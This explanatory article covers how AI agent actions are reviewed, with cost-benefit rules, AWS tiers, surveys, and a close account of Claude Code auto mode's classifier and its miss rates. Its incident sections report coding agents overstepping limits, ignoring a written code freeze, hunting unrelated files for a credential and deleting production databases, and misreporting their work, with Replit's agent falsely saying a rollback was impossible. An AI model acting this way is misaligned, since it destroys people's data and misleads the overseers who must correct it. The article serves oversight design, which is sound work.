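# Review architecture for AI agent systems: what runs automatically, what pauses and who owns the final decision

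## What a review architecture decides

A review architecture is the set of rules and roles that determines which of an AI agent's actions need a check, who performs the check and what follows from the result. An AI agent uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. Review is necessary because an agent can use its tools to pay out money, change a customer database or install new code, and a mistake can do damage before anyone reads the output.

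Organisations had to decide which work to review long before AI. Banks ask for a second signature on large payments, and factories inspect some incoming parts and accept others unchecked. With AI agents, organisations must also make this decision for routine clerical and technical work. People used to handle that work themselves, so nobody had to decide whether a person should look at it.

### One refund request

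For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a $500 coffee machine arrived with a cracked boiler, attaches a photo and asks for a refund. The agent retrieves the order, checks the date and photo against the shop's returns policy, and drafts an instruction for the payment system to return $500 to the card used for the order. This instruction is still a proposal, and no money has moved.

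A layer of software that engineers call the harness sits between the proposal and the payment. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the runtime environment around the model, with its constraints, feedback loops and control points. A gate is a control point that holds an action until a person or an automated check allows it. Suppose the shop lets refunds under $100 through and holds larger ones. The $500 refund joins a queue, an employee compares the photograph with the order and approves the refund, and the payment system sends the money. The employee's check is called a prior review because it happens before the action takes effect.

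She may also be unable to tell whether the boiler cracked in transit or on the customer's kitchen floor, in which case she hands the request to the returns manager. Escalation means handing a person or a higher authority a case that the agent is not allowed or not able to settle. An agent can escalate too, for instance when the policy has no clause on damaged goods. The returns manager is the decision owner, the named person or role that has authority to accept or refuse the result and answers for it afterwards.

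No one reviews refunds under $100 before they go out, but once a week an accountant checks a sample of fifty against the orders. This is retrospective review, which checks all actions or a sample of them after they have taken effect. This week she finds one refund for goods that arrived intact. How much that error matters depends partly on reversibility, meaning how fully, how quickly and at what cost the shop can undo the payment. Cancelling a pending transfer takes a click, while recovering money that a customer spent a month ago may cost more than the refund was worth. It also depends on the blast radius, which is the number of people, systems or records that one wrong action can affect. A wrong refund affects one customer, but if the agent can edit the returns policy, one bad edit affects every customer who writes in afterwards.

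A check can fail in two ways. A miss lets through a harmful action or wrong result, such as a refund on a forged photograph. A false alarm stops a harmless action or correct result, such as a $500 refund that an honest customer then waits a week to receive. Reviewers are also prone to approval fatigue, a decline in attention as requests accumulate. An employee who has already approved two hundred valid refunds that day will probably look less closely at the next one, and the log will show the same approval whether or not the employee looked closely.

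### Five design questions

Whoever sets up a review architecture for AI agents must decide what runs without review, what pauses for it, where doubtful cases go, who makes the final decision, and what happens to wrong work and the lessons from it.

Engineering teams seem to choose work for agents largely by how easily they can undo a mistake. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries by the monitoring software maker Splunk. Respondents commonly use agents to look for the causes of faults, tune alerts and draft instructions for handling incidents, but about a quarter never let an agent write new code. Bad code in a live system is a larger problem than a bad alert threshold, which an engineer can reverse in a minute.

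Pausing an action for review makes the customer wait and takes a reviewer's time. The queue also needs a rule for hours when no reviewer is available, because otherwise a refund stalls. Doubtful cases need to go to someone with more knowledge or authority than the first reviewer. If a returns manager sees only the same blurred photograph, escalation adds little besides delay.

Many firms have not settled who owns the final decision. In Splunk's survey, 38% of respondents said that their organisation had not decided which team is responsible for a misbehaving agent: the data scientists who built the model, the engineers who run the infrastructure, or the security team. In a broader survey of 3,600 business decision-makers by the research firm Vanson Bourne, 37% said that AI had created confusion about who owns a decision, according to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to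 work better* (2026).

The shop can reverse a mistaken refund or write it off, but neither prevents the next one. To do that, somebody has to find out whether the agent misread the photograph, the policy was out of date or the $100 threshold was too high, and then fix the cause. For actions that don't go through a gate, this knowledge comes mainly from retrospective review, so a shop that lets small refunds through and never samples them does not know its error rate.

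### Three tiers at AWS

*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a page of design guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides an agent's actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and they run immediately. Notify actions are medium-risk and also run immediately, but an operator is notified. Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible, and they wait for a person's explicit consent.

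AWS recommends writing the tiers as machine-readable policies that a gateway enforces before the agent can execute anything, rather than relying on documentation alone. An automated filter removes proposals that plainly violate policy and leaves the ambiguous ones for people. Each review request should describe the action and include the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and the run's history. If the reviewer does not respond in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. For the shop, a safe default would presumably be to hold the money and tell the customer so, since automatic approval after an hour would let the money go out without review. The system logs who made each decision, when and why.

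The notify tier appears to be the weakest of the three because it protects the shop only if the operator reads the notice while the action is still easy to undo. The approve tier may be too broad, because AWS assigns irreversible actions to it whatever their size. An email can't be unsent, so taken literally, this rule would make every routine order confirmation wait for approval. To assign actions to tiers more sensibly, a designer needs to estimate the burden and benefit of a check.

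### When a check pays for itself

Four quantities are enough for a first estimate. Let p be the chance that an item is wrong, L the loss if a wrong item passes, d the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong item, and c the cost of reviewing one item, including delay and false alarms.

Without review, the average loss per item is p × L. With review, the share 1 − d of the wrong items still gets through, and the shop pays c on every item, right or wrong. The average cost is then c + p × (1 − d) × L. Review is the cheaper course when this sum is smaller than p × L, and after subtracting the common terms the condition is:

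p × L × d > c

Suppose that 2% of proposed refunds are wrong, that a wrong one costs $500, and that a review costs $4. Without review, the expected loss is $10 per refund. A reviewer who catches 60% of wrong refunds (d = 0.6) saves $6 per refund reviewed, which is more than the review costs, but one who catches 10% (d = 0.1) saves only $1. Review breaks even at d = 0.4. Whether it saves money therefore depends on the reviewer's detection rate, which few firms are likely to know for their own staff, although they can measure it by planting known errors in the queue.

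The $4 combines three costs. Three minutes of an employee's time at $50 an hour come to $2.50, and the delay might cost another 50 cents. If she wrongly stops 5% of the correct refunds and each false alarm costs $20 in complaints and rework, that adds about a dollar per item. A stricter reviewer raises both d and c, so stricter review is not always better.

Reversibility and blast radius both affect L. If the shop can recover nine in ten wrong payments at little expense, L falls to around $50, and even a perfect reviewer saves only $1 per refund, so the shop should remove the gate. Retrospective review may still be worthwhile, since it delays nobody and can cover just a sample of refunds. If the agent can also edit the returns policy, the chance of error might be the same 2% but the loss $50,000. A reviewer who catches one bad edit in ten then saves an average of $100 per edit and costs $4,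 but the expected loss is still $900 per edit. A check can therefore be worth its cost under this rule and still not be good enough. Here the shop would probably do better to remove the agent's permission to edit the policy.

### Chow's reject option and Deming's inspection rule

The reasoning goes back at least to Chow's 1970 paper on pattern recognition, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which studied systems that can decline to classify an input, or "reject" it. A system that rejects more inputs makes fewer errors but leaves more work for someone else, and Chow derived the best rule for balancing the two. When rejecting is also assigned a loss, as in the later paper *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the system should abstain if the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from rejecting.

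If every error costs the same amount L, Chow's condition becomes p × L > c, which is the break-even rule with d set to 1. Rejection has a fixed price in this model, which leaves out any mistakes made by whoever receives the case. Under this rule, the refund agent would send a person every request with more than a 0.8% chance of being wrong ($4 divided by $500). The threshold rises to about 1.3% if the reviewer catches 60% of errors, and to 8% if the reviewer catches 10%.

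W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician of quality control, derived a similar formula for factory inspection. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets out the rule from his book *Out of the Crisis*. Inspecting one part costs k1, and repairing the finished product costs k2 if a defective part gets into it. The cheapest policy is to inspect nothing when the average share of defective parts is below k1/k2, and everything when it is above. In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every incoming integrated circuit at 30 cents apiece. A bad circuit cost $30 to repair later, so the break-even share was 1%, but only 0.015% of the circuits were bad. The firm was wasting nearly 30 cents on each circuit, or $17.76 on a set with sixty of them. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents or correct a mistake later for $500. One transaction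 in a thousand was wrong, twice the break-even share, so checking every transaction was cheaper.

Deming's rule leads to checking every part or none because it uses one average for the whole stream, so the cheaper choice for one part is the cheaper choice for all. Chow's rule uses each item's own chance of error, so it can pick out the doubtful ones. An agent's designer often has information somewhere between the two. If the agent's stated confidence in a refund helps predict whether the refund is wrong, the gate can sort case by case. Otherwise, the designer can still group refunds by size or type of goods, estimate p and L for each group, and apply Deming's rule to each.

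### Known odds and independent errors

The break-even rule treats p and L as known. Deming allowed this only if the process was in statistical control, meaning that its error rate varied only within stable limits, and the firm kept inspecting enough parts to confirm that it still did. His "no inspection" therefore always included some sampling. Emmanuel Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems in manufacturing, analysed several factory cases and found that practice followed Deming's criterion and that full inspection saved money where the criterion called for it. Deming wanted to improve the process until full inspection could stop, but in several of the cases the factories had not achieved this after a long time, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

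An agent's error rate is probably less stable than a machine tool's. A new model version, a reworded instruction or a new kind of fraud can change p overnight, after which last month's sample no longer measures the current process. Estimates for single cases can also be wrong, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule then no longer gives the best trade-off. The paper proposes separate thresholds for separate classes of data, which for the shop might mean one for electronics and another for clothing. L is often no better known than p. The firm can put a figure on a wrong refund but not on a leaked customer file, and part of the loss falls on people outside the firm, whom it leaves out of its calculations.

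The rule also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose the agent misreads one clause of the returns policy and pays four hundred wrong refunds in an afternoon. The average over a year may still be 2%, but the loss comes all at once, and a reviewer who understood the first case could have prevented the rest. Reviewers' errors may not be independent either. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors together catch 84% if their misses are independent, but if both overlook the same forged photographs, the second review costs another $4 and adds nothing. This is a reason to be cautious about using one AI model to check another with similar training.

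European and Singaporean rules on human oversight can also affect whether a person must do the check, regardless of how much it saves.

### What firms report doing

Evidence on how companies answer these questions comes mostly from surveys. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a survey by the technology outlet VentureBeat about changes to production, the live systems that a business runs on. In July 2026, 75% of respondents said that their organisation already allowed certain changes based on automated evaluation results, without human review, or was building towards this within a year. In August the figure was 56%, made up of 32% that already allowed this for specific low-risk agents or changes and 24% that were working towards it. The August figure covers only organisations that deploy autonomous agents. The share expecting to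 keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

VentureBeat had 140 respondents in August, of whom 16% deployed no autonomous agents, so the 56% is based on roughly 118 people. A random sample of that size would have a sampling error of about nine points either way, but this sample was not random. The July and August groups were separate and self-selected, drawn from VentureBeat's readers and panel members. Final purchasing decision-makers made up 44% of the July group and 53% of the August group, though the fall also appears among them alone, from 88% to 61%. A stronger reason for doubt is that use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. That is a large change for four weeks, and it suggests that the two groups differed in other ways. The drop is large enough to take seriously, but it does not establish that the wider market has shifted,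 and the survey does not explain it.

VentureBeat's earlier report *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) covered 157 enterprises and put the share allowing or building such deployment at 66%, possibly because it also counted firms without autonomous agents. Only 5% fully trusted automated evaluation, and the rest had reason for doubt. In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before deployment said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests within the past year and then failed in front of customers. This figure can't be used to calculate d for those tests, because nobody counted the failures the tests caught.

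Surveys with other questions produced very different results. In Vanson Bourne's, more than half of managers at companies with over $500 million in revenue said their AI could act within defined rules without routine review or finish whole processes without approval, but the question also covered chatbots and older process automation. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI edges closer to everyday production use* (2026) summarises a report by the software company Dynatrace, which found that people verify more than two thirds of agents' decisions. In PYMNTS research on large US companies, only 20% would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently. The results differ partly because the surveys count different things. One firm could raise the headline figure in the Vanson Bourne, Dynatrace and VentureBeat surveys if it let its chatbot answer customers unreviewed, had people verify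 most of its agents' decisions and allowed minor code changes on automated tests alone.

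## Two deleted databases: how speed multiplies an error

Coding agents deleted the production databases of two companies, one in July 2025 and the other in April 2026. Both companies had given their agent written safety instructions, but neither system blocked the deletion until a person approved it. Both companies eventually got their data back.

### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build and sell business software. He was testing Replit, a platform whose AI agent builds and runs applications from plain-language requests. According to SaaStr, after nine days and more than 100 hours of testing, the agent deleted a production database with 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin announced the loss on X on 18 July, in a post that SFist (2025) reproduces.

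The deletion happened during what Fortune (2025) calls a "code and action freeze", when nobody is supposed to change the live system. SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. However, the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce one. The agent also had direct access to live data because Replit used a single database for development and production. Lemkin's team had assumed there were two. Lemkin had told the agent to show him every proposed change first, but the platform allowed commands to run before he had seen them.

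Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the main facts on 20 July. In a post that NDTV quotes, he wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible. SaaStr's account does not include how long the deletion took. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data, as the software engineer Jack Vanlightly notes.

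Replit then began giving each application separate development and production databases and restricted the agent to the development side by default. Developers had to move changes into production themselves, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, so this step became a gate. Replit also made restoring easier and gave the agent access to the company's own documentation. Tom's Hardware reports that Masad promised a mode for planning without touching the code. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

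### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of the company's data in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X on Saturday 25 April 2026. Some news reports date the deletion to that Saturday, but his post dates it to the previous afternoon.

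The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a mismatch in login credentials. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. In nine seconds, a single command deleted the volume that held the production database.

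In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway confirms the token, the command and the target. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletion through the API took effect immediately.

PocketOS had its own safety rules for the project, and Cursor's rules barred the agent from running destructive commands in git, a system for tracking versions of code, unless the user requested them. This deletion went through Railway's API, so even a filter that strictly enforced the git rule would not have blocked it. Cursor can also ask for approval before it runs terminal commands, but Crane does not say whether he had this turned on. In *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, a forum thread about another customer's loss, Cursor's staff recommended requiring manual approval for destructive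 commands.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt what it could from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. On Sunday, Railway restored the data within half an hour of its chief executive contacting Crane, according to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026). The recovery was apparently complete, as reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

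Crane and Railway disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so both were deleted together. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Either way, PocketOS had to wait for Railway's staff to restore its recent data. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, added a delay for deleting backups, and promised to make each token's scope clearer.

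### The agents' own explanations

In both cases, the customer and the vendor agree on what the agent deleted. The agents' explanations of why they did it are much weaker evidence. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment". The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A language model writes such an explanation afterwards, when asked, and the explanation may be plausible but have little to do with what led to the command.

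Replit's agent claimed to have destroyed all versions of the database. This was false and easy to check, because Replit's introductory guide already described a rollback that included database changes, as The Stack points out. Lemkin could have lost his data for good by believing the agent. The PocketOS agent's answer, which Crane presents as a confession, suggests that the safety rules were in the text the model was working from, since the agent quoted one of them, but it can't show why the agent ran the command.

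### Errors released before anyone intervenes

An agent's speed matters most when it repeats a mistake. The expected number of errors that get out before someone stops the work is:

errors released = actions per hour × error rate × hours until detection

Suppose a person updates 20 customer records an hour, gets 1% of them wrong, and works for two hours before a colleague notices and stops them. That person makes 20 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.4 errors on average. An agent with the same error rate that updates 2,000 records an hour makes 40 in the same two hours. To get back to 0.4, the company must stop the agent after 72 seconds or cut its error rate to 0.01%. It could also do some of both, for example by stopping the agent after 12 minutes and cutting the error rate to 0.1%.

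If nobody intervened, the person and the agent would each make about 40 mistakes in a job of 4,000 records. The agent would finish within a morning, while the person would take 200 hours, or five working weeks, which would give someone a good chance of spotting a pattern in the mistakes.

A human reviewer can hardly meet a limit of 72 seconds. The agent makes an error about once every three minutes, so an alarm that goes off only when a wrong record appears is too late to keep the average at 0.4 errors. A reviewer who checks 20 randomly chosen records an hour would take about five hours to find the first error, even if she recognised every error she saw, and by then the agent would have released about a hundred. It is more practical to make the agent stop after every 40 records until an automated check has passed them, because a batch of that size contains 0.4 errors on average, however quickly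 the agent works.

### Why the formula fails for a single deletion

The formula assumes that stopping the agent prevents further losses, but stopping it doesn't help when one irreversible action has already done all the damage. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, and the volume would still have been gone if he had done so within ten seconds. The company has to prevent such a command from running or make its effect reversible.

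A 48-hour delay before deletion gives people time to notice a mistake and cancel the deletion before any data is lost. Someone will probably notice a missing production database within minutes, but an archive that staff open once a quarter could be permanently deleted before anyone looks for it.

### Technical limits on irreversible actions

Separating test and production systems would have kept Replit's agent from reaching live data, as long as the separation held. But customers can undo it. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's forum, one user called the new arrangement "a little annoying" during active development, and another suggested connecting the live application to the development database. Replit's documentation also warns that an application may use a different database that the customer connected. PocketOS's agent was working in a separate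 staging environment, but the token it found also gave it access to production.

Narrow credentials address this weakness. Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered tokens for a single workspace or project, which customers could narrow to one environment. He conceded that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the production volume. But these limits only restrict where a token works, and Crane also wanted to restrict what it can do. Unless Railway also restricted its operations, a token for managing domains in production might still have been able to delete the production database.

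Railway now encourages customers to connect agents through a server that issues short-lived tokens and offers a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. The PocketOS agent did its damage by calling the API directly with a stored token, and an agent could do so again if a similar token were still on the machine.

Delayed deletion protects only against the commands it covers. In May 2026, after Railway had extended its delay to the API, a customer accidentally replaced a production volume. According to the reply in muckenhammer-create's *Production Data Loss* (2026), the 48-hour period applies to deleted volumes but not to wiped ones. Wiping destroys the data but leaves the volume in place. A designer therefore has to list every command that can destroy data, including those that overwrite it, and make sure the agent can't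 end the delay early.

Backups also need to be out of the agent's reach. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, a warning Crane quoted after the loss. Railway's later guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, repeats it and recommends exporting copies to separate storage, since only these survive the deletion of a volume or a whole project. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a service that keeps backups in vaults, independently of the volume, from the start. Separate storage does not protect the copies if the agent holds a credential that can delete them. Railway's guide also recommends practising a restore and recording how long it takes and how old the copy is. Such a drill would have shown PocketOS that its latest usable copy was three months old.

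Crane also wanted destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a code sent to a person's phone. A prompt to type "DELETE" would not be enough, because an agent can type the word. Some coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, also check actions automatically before running them.

### Could a person have done the same?

One objection is that these were ordinary failures of access control, and that a person could have caused them. The PocketOS case comes close to a direct test of this. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway customer, antjanlaban, describes deleting the wrong production volume with the same API command on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. The post mentions no AI agent. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and did not mention the offsite copies that Railway described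 two weeks later. The dangerous command was therefore already available before the agent used it, and Railway had recently seen what it could do. A writer at The Daily WTF, a website about software blunders, also focused on the token's "god-level privileges".

The two deletions still differ in an important way, because the customer meant to delete a volume and picked the wrong one, while the PocketOS agent's task did not call for deleting anything. The agent searched an unrelated file for a credential that would let it do so. A human contractor might do this too, but most would presumably ask first, and few would keep changing a system after eleven written warnings to stop. Abdelwahab argues that agents follow requests less closely than people do, and that an agent often lacks accurate information about which systems a command will affect. His employer has an interest in blaming the agent,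 just as Crane has an interest in blaming the vendors, but the events at PocketOS fit his description.

Speed also matters even when a single action does all the damage. Suppose one action in 100,000 triggers a hidden weakness, such as an access token with too many permissions. A person taking 20 actions an hour would trigger it about once every 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years. An agent taking 2,000 actions an hour would trigger it about once every 50 hours. A weakness that causes no harm for years while only people use the system might therefore cause damage in an agent's first week.

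Nobody has counted how often agents and people delete production data per hour of work, so two incidents can't show which is more dangerous. The objection is largely right about the remedy, since separate databases, narrower tokens, delayed deletion and protected backups guard against people as well as agents. But it is a poor reason to delay those repairs, because an agent leaves less time to find the weaknesses before they cause damage.

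## Claude Code: which actions run, which are checked and which stop

Separate databases and narrow tokens limit what an agent can reach. Auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, adds a check on what the agent does within those limits. Before the agent takes an action that could cause real damage, a second AI model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, decides whether to allow it.

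Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, explains why the company built the feature. Claude Code used to ask the user before running commands or changing files, and users accepted 93% of these requests. Those who tired of the prompts could confine the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that needs new settings for each extra capability, or switch off the checks. In incidents Anthropic logged internally, one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code server, and another tried to change the structure of a production database.

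In one of the post's examples, an agent ran into a login error partway through a task and searched configuration files for other access tokens. Auto mode should block that search, because any token the agent finds may belong to a different task. The example closely resembles what happened at PocketOS a month later, but PocketOS's agent was running in Cursor, so auto mode wasn't involved.

### The three tiers

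Actions in the first tier run immediately. They include uses of tools that can't change the system, such as reading files and searching text, and commands that the user has approved in advance with a narrow rule, such as running a code formatter. Auto mode ignores broad rules because they would keep the classifier from checking the commands most able to cause damage. A rule that allows every Python command, for example, allows anything a Python program can do. Such rules are common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule pre-approving shell commands by June; 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules that amounted to the same thing. A firm that doesn't want to rely on its developers' narrow rules can also send nearly all shell commands to the classifier, which adds a short wait to each.

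The second tier covers edits to files inside the project, which also run without a check. Developers normally keep a project under version control, so they can review the changes afterwards and reverse them, as long as version control holds an earlier copy of the file. Anthropic's current documentation lists some protected files as exceptions, including Claude Code's own settings and the scripts that run whenever a developer opens a terminal. A bad edit to one of these files can affect far more than the project, so the classifier checks edits to them first.

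Everything else falls into the third tier and goes to the classifier: most shell commands, web requests, connections to outside services, changes to files elsewhere on the machine, and the launch of further agents. The riskiest actions usually wait for a model to check them, rather than for a person as in the AWS scheme.

### Block rules, exceptions and authorisation

The classifier always compares an action with a list of block rules first, then with a list of exceptions, and finally checks whether the user authorised it. It must judge a command by what it would do, however it is worded, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier must consider the script's contents.

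The original list had more than twenty block rules in four groups:

- **Destruction and leaks:** for example, mass deletion in cloud storage or sending internal data outside the company.
- **Weaker security:** switching off logs, or the agent editing its own permissions.
- **Untrusted sources and destinations:** running code from unknown repositories, searching for usable credentials, or sending data to a service the user never mentioned.
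- **Skipped review and harm to others:** releasing software to production without the usual safeguards, or changing a job that someone else started.

The exceptions cover harmless actions that a block rule would otherwise stop, such as installing a software package that the project's files already list.

Anthropic has since changed these rules. In March, the block rules covered pushing code directly to a project's main branch, the version that everyone else builds on. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* shows that by September the classifier allowed these pushes by default but still checked their content. Other rules became stricter, and the classifier now blocks the agent from merging a code change that no person has approved and from deleting a test that guards a security feature.

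The authorisation test is deliberately strict. The user's request sets what the agent may do, and anything the agent decides to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A question such as "Can we fix this?" does not authorise any action. To approve a blocked action, the user has to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a forced push would overwrite. The approval covers that action once, unless the user says it is a standing approval.

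Users can also forbid actions in conversation. If a developer writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until she lifts the ban, even if the agent concludes that the reason for it has passed. Lemkin's code freeze at Replit would have been stronger under this rule, because the classifier rather than the agent would have applied it. But such a ban exists only as text in the conversation, and it can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long one. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which applies before the classifier runs and which no message in the conversation can override.

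By August, Anthropic had added hard denials to the classifier. An exception or a specific request from the user can override ordinary block rules but not hard denials. The built-in hard denial blocks sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can also add their own hard denials.

### One request: "clean up old branches"

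A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code. Developers keep some branches on their own machines and share others through a server. Suppose a developer types "clean up old branches". The agent first lists the branches, which runs immediately because it changes nothing. If the agent also removes the old names from a notes file in the project, that edit falls into the second tier and runs too. The agent then issues a command to delete every branch on the shared server whose name fits a pattern. This command is neither a read-only action nor a file edit, and none of the user's rules cover it, so it goes to the classifier.

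The command would destroy work that existed before the session began, which matches a block rule, and no exception applies. The classifier then checks whether the developer authorised it. She asked for a clean-up but didn't say which branches she meant, and she may have been thinking only of the copies on her own machine, so the classifier should block the command. Anthropic took this example from its incident log, which records an agent deleting the shared branches.

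The agent could now ask the developer which branches she wants to remove. If she answers "delete fix-login and old-search from the server", she has named the action and its targets, so the classifier can let that deletion through. She has to answer one question, about the only step that could have deleted her colleagues' work.

### Why the classifier does not read the agent's reasons

The classifier receives the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run. Claude Code removes the agent's own commentary. An agent might write that a deletion is safe because the user implicitly approved it, and this could persuade the classifier. The agents' explanations after the two database deletions were poor evidence of what had happened, and there is little reason to put more trust in explanations given before an action.

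Claude Code also withholds from the classifier most of what the agent's tools return, such as the text of web pages. An attacker can plant instructions in a page to hijack the agent, a technique called prompt injection. A separate filter scans what the tools return and warns the agent about anything suspicious. If a planted instruction misleads the agent anyway, the classifier judges the resulting command without having read the instruction.

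Because the classifier isn't given the agent's messages or tool results, it can't check whether the agent looked up the number of a job it wants to cancel or made it up. But when Anthropic tested adding them, the classifier got worse at catching overreaching actions. Giving it only the commands produced the fewest misses but also led it to block things the user had plainly requested. Anthropic has since given the classifier some extra facts, such as whether a project contains unsaved work that a command would discard. Claude Code checks this itself, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on what the agent says.

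The classifier and the agent are both Claude models. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. Hiding the agent's reasons from the classifier stops the agent from arguing for its mistake, but both may still make the same mistake, and the published test does not measure how often that happens.

### The March 2026 test

The classifier works in two stages to save time and money. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through that action before deciding whether to block it. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

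| Test set | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | Harmless actions stopped | 8.5% (about 850) | 0.4% (about 40) |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Actions missed | 6.6% (3 or 4) | 17% (9) |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Attempts missed | 1.8% (18) | 5.7% (57) |

The counts are calculated from Anthropic's percentages, and the first row assumes that nearly all of the 10,000 actions were harmless. The second stage examines only the actions that the first has flagged, so it can release those actions but can't block any that the first stage let through. It cleared about 810 of the 850 false alarms, but it also released five or six of the overreaching actions that the first stage had stopped.

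The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, with 9 misses. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%, and even that range assumes the cases are typical. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should read, so the miss rate may be somewhat higher on new cases.

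The 0.4% false-positive rate is much more precise, but the share of refusals that are false alarms also depends on how rare overreaching actions are, and Anthropic does not give that figure. If 10 in 10,000 actions overreached, the classifier would stop about 8 of them and about 40 harmless actions, so about five in six refusals would be false alarms.

This makes refusals hard to interpret. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a refusal, and calls this evidence that the classifier "is doing real work". That may be true, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 25 harmless actions has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one refusal. Gusto would have to examine the refused actions to know whether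 the classifier was useful.

### Consent to a task and consent to its consequences

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified a dangerous action, such as a deletion or a forced push, but wrongly counted it as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change awaiting review). The agent could do this with a forced push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server and can destroy a colleague's work, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the classifier treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one.

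The error is hard to remove because people rarely spell out every step they expect. A classifier that accepted only literal instructions would refuse much of the work users want done. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The current requirement that an approval name the dangerous detail is aimed at this kind of mistake. However, the August announcement reports different tests from the one with 52 cases, so the requirement's effect on the 17% is unknown.

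Anthropic considers auto mode, which misses 17% of overreaching actions, a large improvement for someone who had switched off every check, but concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command carefully. Anthropic later argued for making auto mode the default, partly because a study of 1,053 paid testers suggests that few people read so carefully.

### After a refusal

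After a refusal, the session continues, and the agent is told to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one more attempt by the agent, a much smaller delay than the week an honest customer might wait for a refund. This is partly why the classifier can be strict.

If the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question. If false alarms were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, three in a row would turn up about once in 16 million sequences of three, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Either the agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't, or the classifier lacks some fact and keeps making the same mistake. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the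 firm's systems, such as the fact that a certain server belongs to the company. Twenty scattered false alarms would take about 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate, so a very long session could reach the second limit without anything being wrong.

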